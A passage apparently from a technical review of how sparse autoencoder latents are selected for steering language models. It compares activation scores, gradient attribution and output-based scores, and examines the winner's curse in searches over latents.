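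With *k* = 100 and three neighbours for each core latent, this gives about 25 core latents and 75 neighbours if none overlap. The pool stops at rank 200, so a split latent that scores too low to make the pool still can't be selected.

The method improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of score, task and model, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points, and nine gains were below 1 point. Seven of the 24 were not significant even at the lenient threshold of 0.1. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, came from the combination in which a larger *k* made Llama 2 collapse. In the larger Gemma 3 12B, success rose in 11 of 12 cases, with a median change of 0.9 points. The choice of score mattered far more, with Llama 2's success rate on the film reviews ranging from 45.1% to 65.6% across the scores Liu and colleagues used.

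Similarity seems to be responsible for the improvement, since replacing the neighbours with random latents from the same pool lowered success on Gemma's toxicity task by 2.0 to 6.1 points. But a close neighbour need not have a related meaning. One core latent, labelled as strong frustration or anger, had a sensible neighbour for profanity, with a cosine similarity of 0.20. Another, for differing perspectives in relationships, had a neighbour for women's health issues in the workplace, with a much higher similarity of 0.54.

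Splitting is less of a problem when steering with a single latent than when ablating one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that ablating one latent leaves intact any others that carry the same concept, so the test understates the ablated latent's importance. Adding that latent's direction can still produce the behaviour. Khan and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours needed smaller coefficients to make a model refuse requests. In a ranking by steering effect, splitting is more likely to fill several of the top places with versions of one concept than to understate that concept's importance.

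### Effects that don't add up

Even a perfect ranking of individual effects can produce a poor set. Suppose that an experimenter steers along latent A with coefficient *x* and along latent B with coefficient *y*, and that the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$E(x,y) = 10x - 5x^2 + 8y - 4y^2 - cxy$$

Alone, A works best at *x* = 1, with a gain of 5 points, and B works best at *y* = 1, with a gain of 4. The number *c* measures how much the two get in each other's way:

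| Relationship | *c* | Gain from both at their own best coefficients | Gain from both after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Redundant | 4 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Interfering | 7 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

The two latents are redundant if, for example, they correct mostly the same answers. B then adds nothing to A. They interfere if they do worse together than either does alone, perhaps because they push the model too far in a shared direction. Retuning recovers much of the loss by weakening both pushes, but the interfering pair still barely beats A alone.

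The best pair may also leave out the second-best latent. If *c* is 4 and a latent C gains only 3 points alone but is independent of A, then A and C together gain 8 points. A and B together gain only 6.3, even after retuning.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how common such interactions are. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 combinations of 16 latents selected by *CorrSteer*, the correlation method described earlier, and recorded the results on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. They used half of the combinations to fit a model that gives each latent a fixed effect and adds up the effects. On the other half, this model left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding a term for every pair of latents reduced that to 39%.

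The pairwise model estimates 137 parameters from 512 combinations, while the additive model estimates 17, so some of the remaining 39% is probably estimation error. The rest would come from interactions among three or more latents. In either case, individual effects poorly predict what these 16 latents do together. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the combinations was 0.59 for the additive model and 0.78 for the pairwise one.

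Individual effects add up much better in ablation than in steering. When Ma and colleagues removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents at one token, the additive model predicted the order of the results with an average correlation of 0.98 across 18 combinations of model and behaviour. These experiments measured different behaviours from the steering experiments, so the comparison isn't exact. But halving the removals brought the effects even closer to additive in most cases, so large steering pushes may be part of the reason individual effects fail to add up.

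### One latent against many

The composite direction *δ* in *MoRFI* is an extreme case of steering with many latents, since it combines every latent that differs between the two models. Most of the leading single latents did better than *δ*.

Dilution could explain much of this. If an experimenter spreads a push of length 4 equally over 100 perpendicular directions, the model moves only 0.4 along each. If most of the benefit comes from one direction, nearly all of the push is wasted or does harm. A longer push would move the model further along the useful direction, but also further along the other 99.

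The comparison favours single latents, though, because they are the best of hundreds that Dimakopoulos and colleagues tried, while *δ* is one vector, fixed in advance. It also doesn't test small sets of well-chosen latents. The leading latents have cosines of only about 0.3 with one another, so they aren't copies of a single direction, and two or three together might do better than one. But they help most with the same kinds of question, mainly about countries and capitals, so their gains may overlap. Steering with pairs of them would show how much.

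Xie argues for using only one latent, because many of those with high activations respond to things such as punctuation. He compared the best single latent with the difference in means of the raw activations, which involves no SAE:

| Task | Model | One latent | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma 2 2B | 18.9% | 13.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Gemma 2 9B | 52.2% | 58.7% |
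| School maths (SVAMP) | Gemma 2 9B | 70.8% | 56.0% |
| Writing in JSON | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 43.9% | 97.6% |
| Lower case only | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| Upper case only | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 81.6% | 65.5% |

The single latent won seven of the eight comparisons on maths, including those not shown here. But adding one word to the prompt had much the same effect. In the smaller model, ending it with "Since" gave 18.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering. One latent may be enough when a simple cue can trigger the behaviour, while JSON seems to need more. Xie didn't steer with several latents at once, so these results don't show whether the top one beats the top *k*.

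*Key Path Identification* comes closer to a direct test, and its results favour a small, well-chosen set. On its 200 development questions for Gemma 2 9B, steering some single latents corrected more answers than steering all the shortlisted latents together. The researchers then steered each of the ten highest-scoring latents in every layer and recorded which other latents became more active. They kept the latents that many others activated, and tested individual latents to choose the layers and the size of the set. The final eight, spread over five layers, did better together than any one did alone.

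The researchers also steered much less strongly when they combined latents. Gemma's single latents worked well at 2.0 times their maximum activation, but the researchers used 0.9 times for the set of eight. Combining the eight at their individual settings would have more than doubled the steering strength.

### The case for activation scores

Activation scores are still useful. *Key Path Identification* and *MoRFI* both rely on activations for their shortlists. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited road scenes to add stop signs or pedestrians, or to turn a green light red. Among the latents that responded most, those that became more active also tended to increase braking when steered. This supports using a score to decide what to test first, but the experiment covered only the most responsive latents, so it can't show how many useful ones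 the score would miss.

Testing sets directly also takes many evaluations. The 40 finalists on one *MoRFI* list form 780 pairs, so trying each pair once would take slightly more evaluations than the entire search for Llama's increasing latents with one sign. Trying 15 coefficients for each latent in a pair gives 225 combinations, or 175,500 evaluations across all pairs. There are about 848 million ways to choose ten latents from the 40.

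Building a set one latent at a time takes far fewer evaluations. Starting from the best single latent, an experimenter needs 39 evaluations to try every partner at a fixed coefficient, and 38 more to find a third latent. This could miss a pair that works well only in combination, but it would avoid most redundant choices. *Key Path Identification* reduces the computation in another way, by recording how latents activate one another on ten examples. This took 3.9 hours on one GPU for 19 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

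A better score would also leave fewer features to test. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed a model's confidence in its next token, instead of by how they activated. In Qwen 2.5 3B, this raised the average steering score from 0.171 to 0.399.

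## Estimating a feature's effect without a full sweep

The full search steers the model along every shortlisted latent and runs it on thousands of questions each time. Several estimates need much less compute, and most of them use the model's later layers as well as its activations. The estimates differ in which steering strengths they are accurate for, which matters because the best strengths in *MoRFI* are large.

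### Why activations are not enough

As the French and English model showed, activations and outputs on ordinary prompts cannot determine an intervention's effect. Guo and colleagues give an even smaller example. The residual stream has two numbers that are equal on every prompt, so *H* = (*X*, *X*), and the output is the second number:

$$F(x_1,x_2) = x_2$$

Adding 1 to the first number doesn't change the output, even though plotting the output against it gives a perfect straight line with a slope of 1.

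A whole family of models fits the same data:

$$F_t(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The two numbers are equal on every prompt, so the last term is zero and the output is *X* whatever *t* is. But adding 1 to the first number changes the output by *t*, which could be any number. Adding 1 to both numbers raises the output by 1 in all of these models, because the prompts already vary in that direction.

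In the general result, *V* is the space of directions in which activations differ between prompts. If an intervention's average change has any component outside *V*, its first-order effect could have any size and either sign without changing any activation or output on ordinary prompts. Any score computed from that data, such as a correlation or a difference in means, would therefore be the same whatever the effect. The proof assumes that adding a linear function to the model's response gives another possible model.

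### Attribution

The gradient of the output, ∇*F*, gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the residual stream changes. A program can compute it with one backward pass through the later layers. If an intervention changes *h* to *h* + Δ(*h*), its attribution is the average, over *N* prompts, of the change multiplied by the gradient:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta(h_i)\cdot\nabla F(h_i)$$

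In the two-number example, the gradient is (0, 1) and the intervention is (1, 0), so the attribution is correctly zero.

Steering makes the same change on every prompt, while ablation removes more where the latent fires more strongly. An invented latent with two prompts shows the difference:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Slope of the output along *d* | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
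| Estimated effect of adding 1 unit | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Estimated effect of ablation | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.25 |

Multiplying the average activation by the average slope would give −0.15 for ablation instead of −0.25, because it leaves out that the latent fires most strongly where the output is most sensitive to it. For 17% to 52% of the latents that Guo and colleagues examined, depending on the model, the missing part was larger than the part that the averages capture.

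Attribution saves computing because the gradient is the same for every latent. After one forward and one backward pass per question, multiplying the gradient by the decoder matrix gives the slope along every latent's direction. For the development questions in *MoRFI*, 10,461 forward and backward passes would cover all 32,768 of Llama's latents and both signs. The two-stage search needs up to 8 million answers for one shortlist and one sign.

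Accuracy has no useful gradient because a tiny change in steering almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so an experimenter has to use a smoother measure. Guo and colleagues use the log probability the model gives the correct answer, which can rise on many questions without changing any of the model's replies.

Attribution is also only a first-order estimate, so it assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the push. Guo and colleagues compare it with a linear probe, which fits a straight line to activations and outputs across prompts and uses the line's slope to predict an intervention's effect. The table gives their three worked examples, with the true average effect added from the formulas:

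| Activations on prompts | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction | Attribution | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | *x*³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (*X*, *X*) | *x*₂ | Add 1 to the first number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | *x*²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first example, the probe's line joins two distant points and is shallower than the curve at either one. Attribution uses the correct slopes at those points but still underestimates the effect, because the curve steepens over the course of the intervention. In the last example, attribution gives twice the true effect because the slope shrinks to zero as the activation does, while the probe happens to be exactly right. Attribution is therefore not always the better estimate for an intervention of a realistic size, and its accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

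### How well attribution predicts real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 (a small model from 2019), Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks ranged from naming capital cities to two-digit subtraction. The researchers used FDFI, an existing activation-based score, to select latents on 7,063 prompts, and measured effects on 1,755 others.

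The table shows the typical size of the attribution as a percentage of the probe's slope, and how often each method predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the probability of the correct answer:

| Model | Attribution relative to probe's slope (median) | Correct sign, attribution | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
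| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

Noise in the fitted lines could produce a gap in size, but not one this large. In simulations where the true slope equalled the attribution, the median ratio was between 6.7% and 22.6%.

The probe's scores of well below 50% on signs mean that it missed many effects, not that it usually got them backwards. It used only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted no change for any latent that was inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong.

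For steering, the researchers compared attribution with the difference between the results of adding and subtracting the same amount, divided by twice that amount. With very small pushes, the two agreed almost perfectly, with a median ratio between 1.000 and 1.001. Attribution was closer than the probe for all 380 pairs of latent and task. But these pushes changed the probability of the correct answer by only about 0.02% to 0.09%, so the agreement mainly confirms that the gradient was correct.

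Larger pushes are a better test of attribution. When the push equalled the latent's highest activation on the evaluation prompts, attribution still had the right sign for 95% to 98% of the FDFI-selected pairs. Its error was more than half the size of its estimate for 4% to 24% of them, depending on the model. At five times the highest activation, the error was that large for 65% to 74%. Attribution was somewhat more accurate for latents selected for their large probe slopes, failing for 39% to 60% of them at that strength.

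For ranking latents, the most relevant result is how often each method put the most influential latent first. Guo and colleagues checked this in 28 combinations of model and task, where random guessing would succeed about 3.3 times. The smaller pushes are in standard deviations of the latent's score across similar prompts:

| Size of push | Attribution | FDFI score | Probe's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
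| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 standard deviations | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Highest activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 × highest activation | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 × highest activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Attribution found the best latent in more than half of the combinations when steering at the highest natural activation, but did little better than guessing at five times that strength. It also had an advantage in this comparison, because it was calculated on the same prompts used to measure the steering effects.

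In a further test on separate prompts, Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten latents by several methods and ablated each set. The sets selected by attribution had larger effects than those selected by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than the difference-in-means sets in 24 combinations and the FDFI sets in 23, but the advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks.

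Attribution's lead in this test is probably due in part to how the researchers chose the sets. They chose the attribution set for the largest combined effect, so its latents should all push the output the same way. Sets chosen by the absolute size of a correlation can mix latents with opposite effects, which cancel out.

### What attribution leaves out

Attribution always predicts that adding and subtracting a latent have equal and opposite effects, so it estimates only the odd part of the effect and misses the even part. The steering comparison doesn't reveal this limitation, because taking the difference between the two effects also removes the even part.

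The even part can determine whether steering helps at all. If attribution were exact, one of the two signs would help for every latent with a nonzero slope, so half of all steering tests would succeed. But only 108 of the 480 tests on latents that *MoRFI* had rejected succeeded. The comparison is rough because those tests measured accuracy instead of probability, but attribution clearly cannot predict the damage that both signs share.

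Attribution is also least reliable for the strong pushes that matter most when ranking latents by their effect on accuracy. Accuracy can change only when answers do, and stronger pushes change more answers. For the FDFI-selected latents, a push equal to the latent's highest activation changed the most likely first token of the answer in 5% to 22% of cases, while a push five times as strong changed it in 30% to 68%.

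The pushes in *MoRFI* are probably in or near that range. The best ones in Gemma 2 9B had lengths of about 102 to 170 and were applied to every token. In the earlier Turkish example, which used a nearby layer of the same model, ablating the two latents removed total lengths of 97 and 24. The *MoRFI* pushes are one to two times as long as the larger of these lengths and four to seven times as long as the smaller.

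Averaging the gradient at several points along the push can improve the estimate. In the *x*²/4 example, averaging the slopes at the start and end gives the exact answer. But the end point differs for each latent, so each latent would need its own passes through the model. A forward pass at the end point already gives the true effect on that prompt, so there is little reason to estimate it from gradients.

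### Weighting activations by gradients

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, use attribution in a method called GradSAE. For each token, they multiply a latent's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then average over the input:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_{n,k}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial z_{n,k}}$$

In this formula, *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the model's score for the answer it gave. The result estimates how much ablating latent *k* would lower that score.

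On reading comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B answered correctly, removing the ten latents with the highest GradSAE scores reduced exact-match accuracy from 100% to 51.2%. Removing the ten with the highest average activations reduced it only to 91.8%. The gradient therefore helps identify which active latents the answer depends on.

The method helped less with steering. The researchers replaced the original latents with the top ten from another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they chose latents by activation alone.

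GradSAE gives a score of zero to any latent that is inactive on the prompt, even if adding it would have a large effect. It is therefore a poor choice for finding latents to add, such as one whose activation fine-tuning has reduced almost to zero. For steering, a better score is the slope along the decoder direction, without multiplying by the activation.

### Scores from a single steered prompt

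Arad and colleagues estimate a latent's usefulness by steering it strongly on one neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They first find the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction most directly promotes, by multiplying that direction by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into a score for each token. For a latent related to hair, these tokens include several forms of "hair".

They then steer with a factor of 10 and find the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, the output score is

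$$S_{out} = P_{steered} - P_{unsteered}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

On a neutral prompt, the unsteered term is usually negligible, so one forward pass is enough.

The rank makes almost no difference to the score. A token with a probability of 1% can rank no lower than 100th, and in Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, a rank of 100 reduces the score by less than 0.04%. The output score is therefore close to the probability of the latent's most likely token after steering. The hair latent described earlier scores 0.808, and the "primary" latent scores 0.000005.

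Arad and colleagues applied the score to *AxBench*, the benchmark on which SAE steering had done so badly. They tested 1,000 pairs of concept and latent in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and discarded latents below various thresholds. The table compares their averages with those that Wu and colleagues had published, including LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights:

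| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published SAE scores. Filtering at the strictest threshold multiplies their own unfiltered score by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement comes from differences between the two experiments, possibly in the sample of instructions or the judging by a language model.

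The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the threshold, while prompting and LoRA were evaluated on all concepts. The output score is good at identifying latents that will steer well, but it doesn't provide replacements for those that won't.

The score works much better for latents that promote particular words, such as one that makes a model talk about hair, than for latents with no fixed set of words to promote, such as one that improves recall of birthplaces, capitals and occupations. It also tests only addition, so it can't identify latents that help when subtracted. High scores are concentrated in the last third of the model's layers, while *MoRFI* steers in the middle, where most scores are low. Filtering by score there might discard latents that affect accuracy through several later layers.

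### Changes in token confidence

The selection method in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* doesn't need a list of expected words. It measures how much steering changes the model's confidence in its next token on a similar neutral prompt. With *p*₁ as the probability of the likeliest token, the version used in the experiments is

$$\Delta C = -\log p_1^{steered} + \log p_1^{unsteered}$$

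A negative Δ*C* means steering made the model more confident. If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, Δ*C* is −1.5, and if it falls from 0.2 to 0.02, Δ*C* is +2.3. The researchers look for latents with large values of either sign.

The average *AxBench* scores for this method and the output score were:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
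| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13% on these averages. The paper's headline average improvement, 52.52%, is higher than all three. The researchers also tried selecting groups of several sizes for each SAE and kept the size that steered best, so some of the improvement over no selection may be due to luck.

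The change in confidence, Δ*C*, is a crude measure of what steering does. If steering a latent replaces one likely word with an unrelated word of the same probability, Δ*C* is zero even though the output has changed. A latent that makes the model repeat one word can have a very large Δ*C*. The score can help an experimenter discard latents that barely affect the output, but the experimenter still has to test whether the rest have the desired effect.

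The same paper examined whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from examples and then predict which new passages would activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

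The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54, and absent in the least sparse. These figures are based on averages for whole SAEs, so they don't measure how well a single latent's interpretability predicts its effect.

When the researchers selected features by token confidence, the correlation fell to −0.07, and they concluded that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful among the most effective features. This conclusion is too strong, because the second correlation uses each SAE's percentage improvement from selection, not its final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the correlation could disappear even if interpretable SAEs remained better at steering.

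### Geometry and the cost of steering

Khan and colleagues estimate how strong a push a latent needs without running the model at all. They define a latent's cost as the smallest coefficient that raises a behaviour *B* by a fixed amount *T*:

$$\alpha^*_k = \min\{\alpha : B_k(\alpha) - B(0) \geq T\}$$

In their experiments, *B* is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses, and *T* is ten percentage points. They compare this measure with the latent's neighbour density, which is the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest decoder directions.

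Their explanation is that a push also moves the model along neighbouring directions. If those directions also promote refusal, their effects add up, so a smaller push should be enough.

A negative correlation supports this, because it means that latents in denser neighbourhoods need smaller coefficients:

| Model | Layer (depth in model) | Correlation of cost with neighbour density |
|---|---|---|
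| Gemma 2 2B | 20 (77%) | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 (85%) | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 (48%) | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 (86%) | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 (47%) | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 (72%) | −0.220 |

The correlation disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, where steering mostly produced incoherent text. In Qwen3 8B, density helped predict whether a latent would respond at all, but not which responsive latents needed the least steering.

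Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank. Density predicted the order of the coefficients but almost none of the variation in their values. The coarse grid is partly responsible, since 87 of the 88 latents that worked at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5.

Another weakness is the keyword-based measure of refusal, which detected only 57.5% of refusals. Khan and colleagues argue that the true correlation is probably stronger than the measured one because of the missed refusals. That is reasonable if the errors are unrelated to density. But if latents in dense neighbourhoods tend to produce stock phrases that the keywords catch, and isolated latents produce milder refusals that they miss, the errors would exaggerate the correlation.

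The method may also depend on how the researchers chose their latents. They selected latents that were more active on safety-related prompts and that affected the output, so many neighbours may well have promoted refusal too. A latent's neighbours could instead work against the target behaviour, and density would not distinguish the two cases. The experiments measured only the effects of adding latents, so they don't show whether density predicts the effect of subtracting them.

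In a search like *MoRFI*'s, density might be most useful for choosing which coefficient to try first. If latents that work best at low coefficients, such as Llama's 10405, have unusually dense neighbourhoods, an experimenter could screen latents with dense neighbourhoods at a low coefficient and the rest at a higher one. Comparing the densities of the latents already ranked would test this idea without more steering.

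### SAE steering and its competitors

Better selection of latents has brought SAE steering much closer to other methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) nearly matched LoRA's performance on *AxBench*, though prompting was still better. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for a latent that fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They discarded latents with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches.

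They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, using 20 instructions and repeatedly testing the chosen strength on held-out instructions. Their results therefore reflect the combined effect of better labels, better selection and more tuning. The results apply to topics with a well-matched latent, whereas prompting works for any topic a person can describe.

Two of their findings suggest that activation scores still have some use. When they selected latents by how well the latents matched the tags, without the output score, steering still produced the labelled topic surprisingly often. They also found that both sparse and less sparse SAEs could steer well, although the study of 90 SAEs had found that interpretability was a useful guide only in the sparser ones. Careful labelling with human tags may make activations more informative than automatic descriptions do.

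### Matching the estimate to the push

For pushes up to about a latent's highest natural activation, attribution is the best of these estimates. It usually has the right sign, covers every latent at once and can use whatever answer the experimenter cares about. Estimating the effect of steering takes only the gradient along the decoder direction, while estimating the effect of ablation also requires multiplying that gradient by the latent's activation on each prompt before averaging.

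An experimenter has to steer the model to estimate a feature's effect at several times its highest activation. Computing the output score or token confidence involves steering at high strength, and both suit searches for features that promote a topic or visibly change the text. Steering on a small sample of factual questions is better for estimating a feature's effect on accuracy, because it measures accuracy itself at the intended strength.

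For example, testing Llama's 421 shortlisted latents with both signs at coefficients of 0.15, 0.4 and 0.7, on 500 questions each, would take about 1.3 million answers. Tuning the best 20 results on all 10,461 development questions would add about 3.1 million. The total would be about 4.4 million answers, or 13% of the up to 34 million that the original search takes for the same shortlists and signs.

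A sample of 500 questions would be large enough to detect only the stronger latents. If steering switches 10% of the answers between correct and incorrect, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points. A gain of 6 points, like that of latent 21682, would be more than four standard errors and easy to detect. The third latent on its list gained only 0.7 points, about half a standard error, which would be indistinguishable from noise.

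Attribution could still improve such a search by adding candidates. Running it once over the whole dictionary would take little compute, and the experimenter could then steer the 100 latents with the largest slopes as well as those the trend tests select. This might recover some useful latents that the trend tests reject, such as latent 32644.

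## Telling real gains from the luck of the search

Each accuracy in a ranking is measured on a finite set of questions, and a different set would give a slightly different figure. Part of a latent's gain can therefore be luck in the choice of questions. A search makes this worse because it tries hundreds of latents and keeps the ones with the largest gains.

### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this problem the winner's curse. In the notation of *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), latent *i* has a true gain *θ_i* and a measured gain *X_i*, which is the true gain plus an error. If the errors average zero and *w* is the latent with the largest measured gain, then

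$$\mathbb{E}[X_w] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i X_i\big] \;\geq\; \max_i \theta_i \;\geq\; \theta_w$$

Although each measurement is unbiased, the largest one is too high on average. If ten latents all have a true gain of 2%, and measurement error is typically about 1.7%, the highest measured gain will be about 4.7% on average.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that "winner's curse" can refer to more than one quantity. With *θ** as the largest true gain of any latent, the error in the winner's score splits into two parts:

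$$X_w - \theta_w = (X_w - \theta^*) + (\theta^* - \theta_w)$$

The left side, the selected winner's curse, matters to someone who plans to steer with the winning latent. The first term on the right is the global winner's curse, which is relevant to someone asking how much accuracy any single latent could recover. The last term is regret, the gain lost by picking the wrong latent.

Tuning adds to the curse because each of the 15 coefficients is another chance for a lucky result. A wide lead, like that of Llama's latent 21682, reduces the curse because the same latent would probably win on any set of questions. The latents ranked third to tenth for Llama are much closer together, so their order could easily change with new questions.

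### How large a gain luck can produce

Dimakopoulos and colleagues don't report how many individual answers each latent changes, so the following is only a rough calculation, with an assumed figure. Suppose that steering changes whether the model is right on 10% of the 10,461 development questions, and that each change is as likely to help as to harm. The net result will typically differ from zero by the square root of the number of changes:

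$$\frac{\sqrt{0.1 \times 10{,}461}}{10{,}461} \approx \frac{32}{10{,}461} \approx 0.31\%$$

This standard error of 0.31 percentage points is 1.7% of Llama's unsteered accuracy of 17.8%. Among 160 latents with no real effect, the best would appear to raise accuracy by about 2.7 standard errors, a relative gain of 4.6%, before any tuning. If all 720 distinct evaluations in the search for that list were independent, the largest gain expected by chance would be about 5.5%. Neighbouring coefficients change many of the same answers, so tuning probably raises the 4.6% by less than this.

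The table compares Llama's four lists with what luck alone would give before tuning:

| Place | Luck, 160 latents | Increasing, added | Increasing, subtracted | Luck, 261 latents | Decreasing, added | Decreasing, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.6% | 7.1% | 20.6% | 4.9% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| 3rd | 3.7% | 4.5% | 6.1% | 4.0% | 17.7% | 3.8% |
| 5th | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
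| 10th | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 10.2% | 1.2% |

Luck can't explain the gains of 20% to 33%. Latent 21682 gained 6.0 percentage points, or about 19 standard errors, and latent 20649 gained 3.7 points, or about 12. All ten decreasing latents that helped when added also had gains well above the values in the luck column.

The gains of 1% to 3% are no larger than luck would produce, and several are smaller, probably because many of Llama's latents do real harm at the screening coefficient and so have little chance of a lucky gain. Some of these small gains may be real, but we can't tell which from the development results.

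An experimenter who saves every answer doesn't need to assume how many change. If steering corrects *a* answers and spoils *b*, the gain in standard errors is approximately

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

Correcting 900 answers and spoiling 280 would give a net gain of 18 standard errors. The third-place latent on 21682's list has a net gain of about 70 answers. If it changed 1,046 answers in total, its gain would be 2.2 standard errors, which is less than the best of 160 useless latents would typically reach by chance.

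### The held-out questions

Testing on new questions removes the winner's curse, because the luck that helped a latent win doesn't carry over to them. Dimakopoulos and colleagues took the leading latent from each of the four lists for each model and steered it in models fine-tuned for six different lengths of time, which gave 72 combinations of latent and training length. They tuned each coefficient on the development questions, then ran each combination once on the 10,481 test questions.

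Steering raised accuracy in 71 of the 72 cases. The exception was Gemma's latent 18360 in the version whose training stopped early, with a loss of 0.5%, and its effect there had also been close to zero in development. After 50 epochs, the average gains of the four latents in each model were:

| Model | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5% | 10.4% |
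| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33.8% | 31.3% |

The average across the three models fell from 23.0% in development to 21.2% on the test questions, so most of the development gain was real. Llama's average rose slightly, which can happen because chance affects test scores too. Gemma's fell by more than a quarter, so its development gains were probably somewhat inflated.

The count of 71 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from measuring the same twelve latents repeatedly on the same questions in closely related models. The size of the gains is better evidence, since the averages of 10% to 31% are far larger than the error of about 1.7% for a single latent.

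The test covers only the twelve leading latents, not the other 108 entries in the lists. Testing all 40 entries for one model would take 40 evaluations, about 1% of the number in Llama's full search. For the weakest entries, the results would be better evidence about the group than about any one latent. A latent with no effect has an even chance of a positive score, and one with a true gain of 2% would still score below zero about one time in eight. But if 20 weak latents had no effect, only about ten should score above zero, so a count close to 20 would suggest that many of the gains were real.

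Testing on new questions also can't show whether a latent helps only because of chance in one fine-tuning run, since the development and test results come from the same fine-tuned models. Repeating the fine-tuning with the data in a different random order would test this.

### Control latents

Even if a gain is real, the trend tests may not have helped find it, because any 160 latents might include a few equally good ones if searched as thoroughly. Dimakopoulos and colleagues addressed this with a control group of ten latents per model. They excluded every latent with a significant trend and took the ten whose average activation changed least between the two ends of the range. Steering with these mostly lowered accuracy sharply, and the few gains were much smaller than those of the leading latents.

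The comparison is uneven because the candidates came from lists of 160 to 713 latents. If one latent in a hundred had a large useful effect, a random group of 160 would have an 80% chance of including at least one, but a group of ten only a 10% chance. The control group could therefore look useless even if the trend tests were no better than picking latents at random.

The researchers' choice of controls may also be a problem. A latent that never fires on the factual questions has an average activation of zero in every version of the model, so its change is also zero, the smallest possible. All ten controls could be latents like this. If so, they differ from the candidates both in having no trend and in being irrelevant to the questions. The 240 rejected latents with large differences in means are a better comparison, although the researchers steered them at only one coefficient.

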